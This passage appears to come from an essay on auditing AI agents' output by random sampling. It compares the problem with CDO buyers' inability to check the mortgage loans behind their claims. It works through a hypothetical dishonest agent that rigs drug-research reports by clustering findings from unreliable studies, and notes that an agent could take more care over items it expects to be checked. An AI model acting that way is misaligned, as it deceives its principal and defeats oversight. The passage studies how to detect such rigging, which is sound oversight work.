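The number of checks needed to detect flaws depends on how common the flaws are and hardly at all on how many items there are. A sample of 300 works about as well for 10 million findings as for 10,000. But the principal can use the sample only to detect that flaws exist and estimate how common they are. To remove them all, the principal would still have to check everything.

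A checker that overlooks flaws needs a larger sample. If 1% of items are flawed and the checker catches 77% of those, as the AI model that labelled logs for Cemri and colleagues did, 300 checks have a 90% chance of finding at least one flaw. The principal needs 388 checks for a 95% chance.

As with a public draw for CDOs, the agent should commit to its finished work, for example by publishing a hash of it, before the principal draws the sample. Otherwise the agent can take more care over the items it knows will be checked.

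The company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so an audit of 300 thorough reviews would cover only about 4% of them. Managers would learn more about the rate of serious defects from this audit than from thousands of approvals without comment, although most individual defects would still get through.

CDO buyers could in principle have drawn such samples. In the pool of New Century loans where an analyst advised Goldman to return 26% of the loans, a random sample of ten loan files would have had a 95% chance of including at least one bad loan. Even for a CDO-squared backed by millions of mortgages, a few hundred files would have given a good estimate of the share of bad loans. But buyers held claims several contracts away from the loans, and the documents they received described the deal rather than each borrower. Some loan files also lacked the borrower's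 income.

The buyer in the Princeton model cannot find lemons by sampling the assets, because a lemon looks like any other asset until it defaults. An AI agent's principal has the same problem only if each source is also impossible to check.

### When the flaw lies in the combination

Checking a sample of single items can't show how an agent combined them. In the drug example, 20,000 of the 400,000 findings come from unreliable studies. A company that checks 300 findings at random will find about 15 biased ones, whether the agent scattered the biased findings or put 80 in each of 15 reports. The audit correctly measures a 5% rate of bias but can't detect the rigging.

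The company has to test the arrangement instead. The simplest test is to repeat the work for each recommended compound, using 400 other studies drawn at random by someone other than the coordinating agent. This assumes enough other studies cover the compound. A worthless compound has only about a 2% chance of being recommended again, while a compound favoured by 65% of sound studies almost always will be. With 15 rigged reports, about 30 compounds need retesting, which requires extracting 12,000 more findings, or 3% of the original work. On average, fewer than one worthless compound would pass.

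Alternatively, the company could repeat the experiments in 1,000 randomly chosen studies, about 50 of which would be unreliable. It could then look up in the log how many of those 50 went into each report. An honest report would contain about two, and a rigged one about eight.

| Check | Findings scattered by chance | 15 reports rigged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 random findings | about 15 biased | about 15 biased |
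| Reports with at least 8 of the 50 known bad studies | about 1 | about 9 |
| Worthless compounds recommended, before a new random draw | about 20 | about 30 |
| Worthless compounds recommended again after it | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |

Computing alone could not prove that these 15 reports were rigged, but the list of known bad studies makes proof possible. Once the company can identify even a tenth of the unreliable studies, it can count them instead of searching for a patch. Repeating 1,000 studies could be very expensive, but the money would go to laboratory work rather than computing.

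AI reports are easy to produce again, so a principal can discard a suspicious combination of reports and replace it. A new random draw would not help a CDO buyer, because he is paid from the loans already in his pool, and knowing how another pool would have performed does not improve them.

### Cost, missing records or hardness

When cost limits checking, the principal can check more by spending more, and when missing records limit it, supplying them removes the limit. A limit from computational hardness would remain even with complete records and a large budget.

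By that standard, the limits researchers have found so far come mainly from cost and missing records. The company in He and colleagues' paper could hire more reviewers, and Laban and colleagues used ordinary comparison programs to find the damage to documents. The investigators at OpenAI needed more time and better logs. Kirgis and colleagues also ran into a different limit, because experts disagree about what counts as good research, and neither money nor records would settle that.

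These studies cannot rule out that cherry-picked sources are computationally hard to detect, because none of them included an agent that hid bad sources on purpose, and few had complete records of how agents combined their inputs. Better logs could make computational hardness more relevant by removing the obstacles that now come first. Even then, it would protect a dishonest agent only where the principal could neither check a fair sample of the sources nor have someone else redraw them at random.
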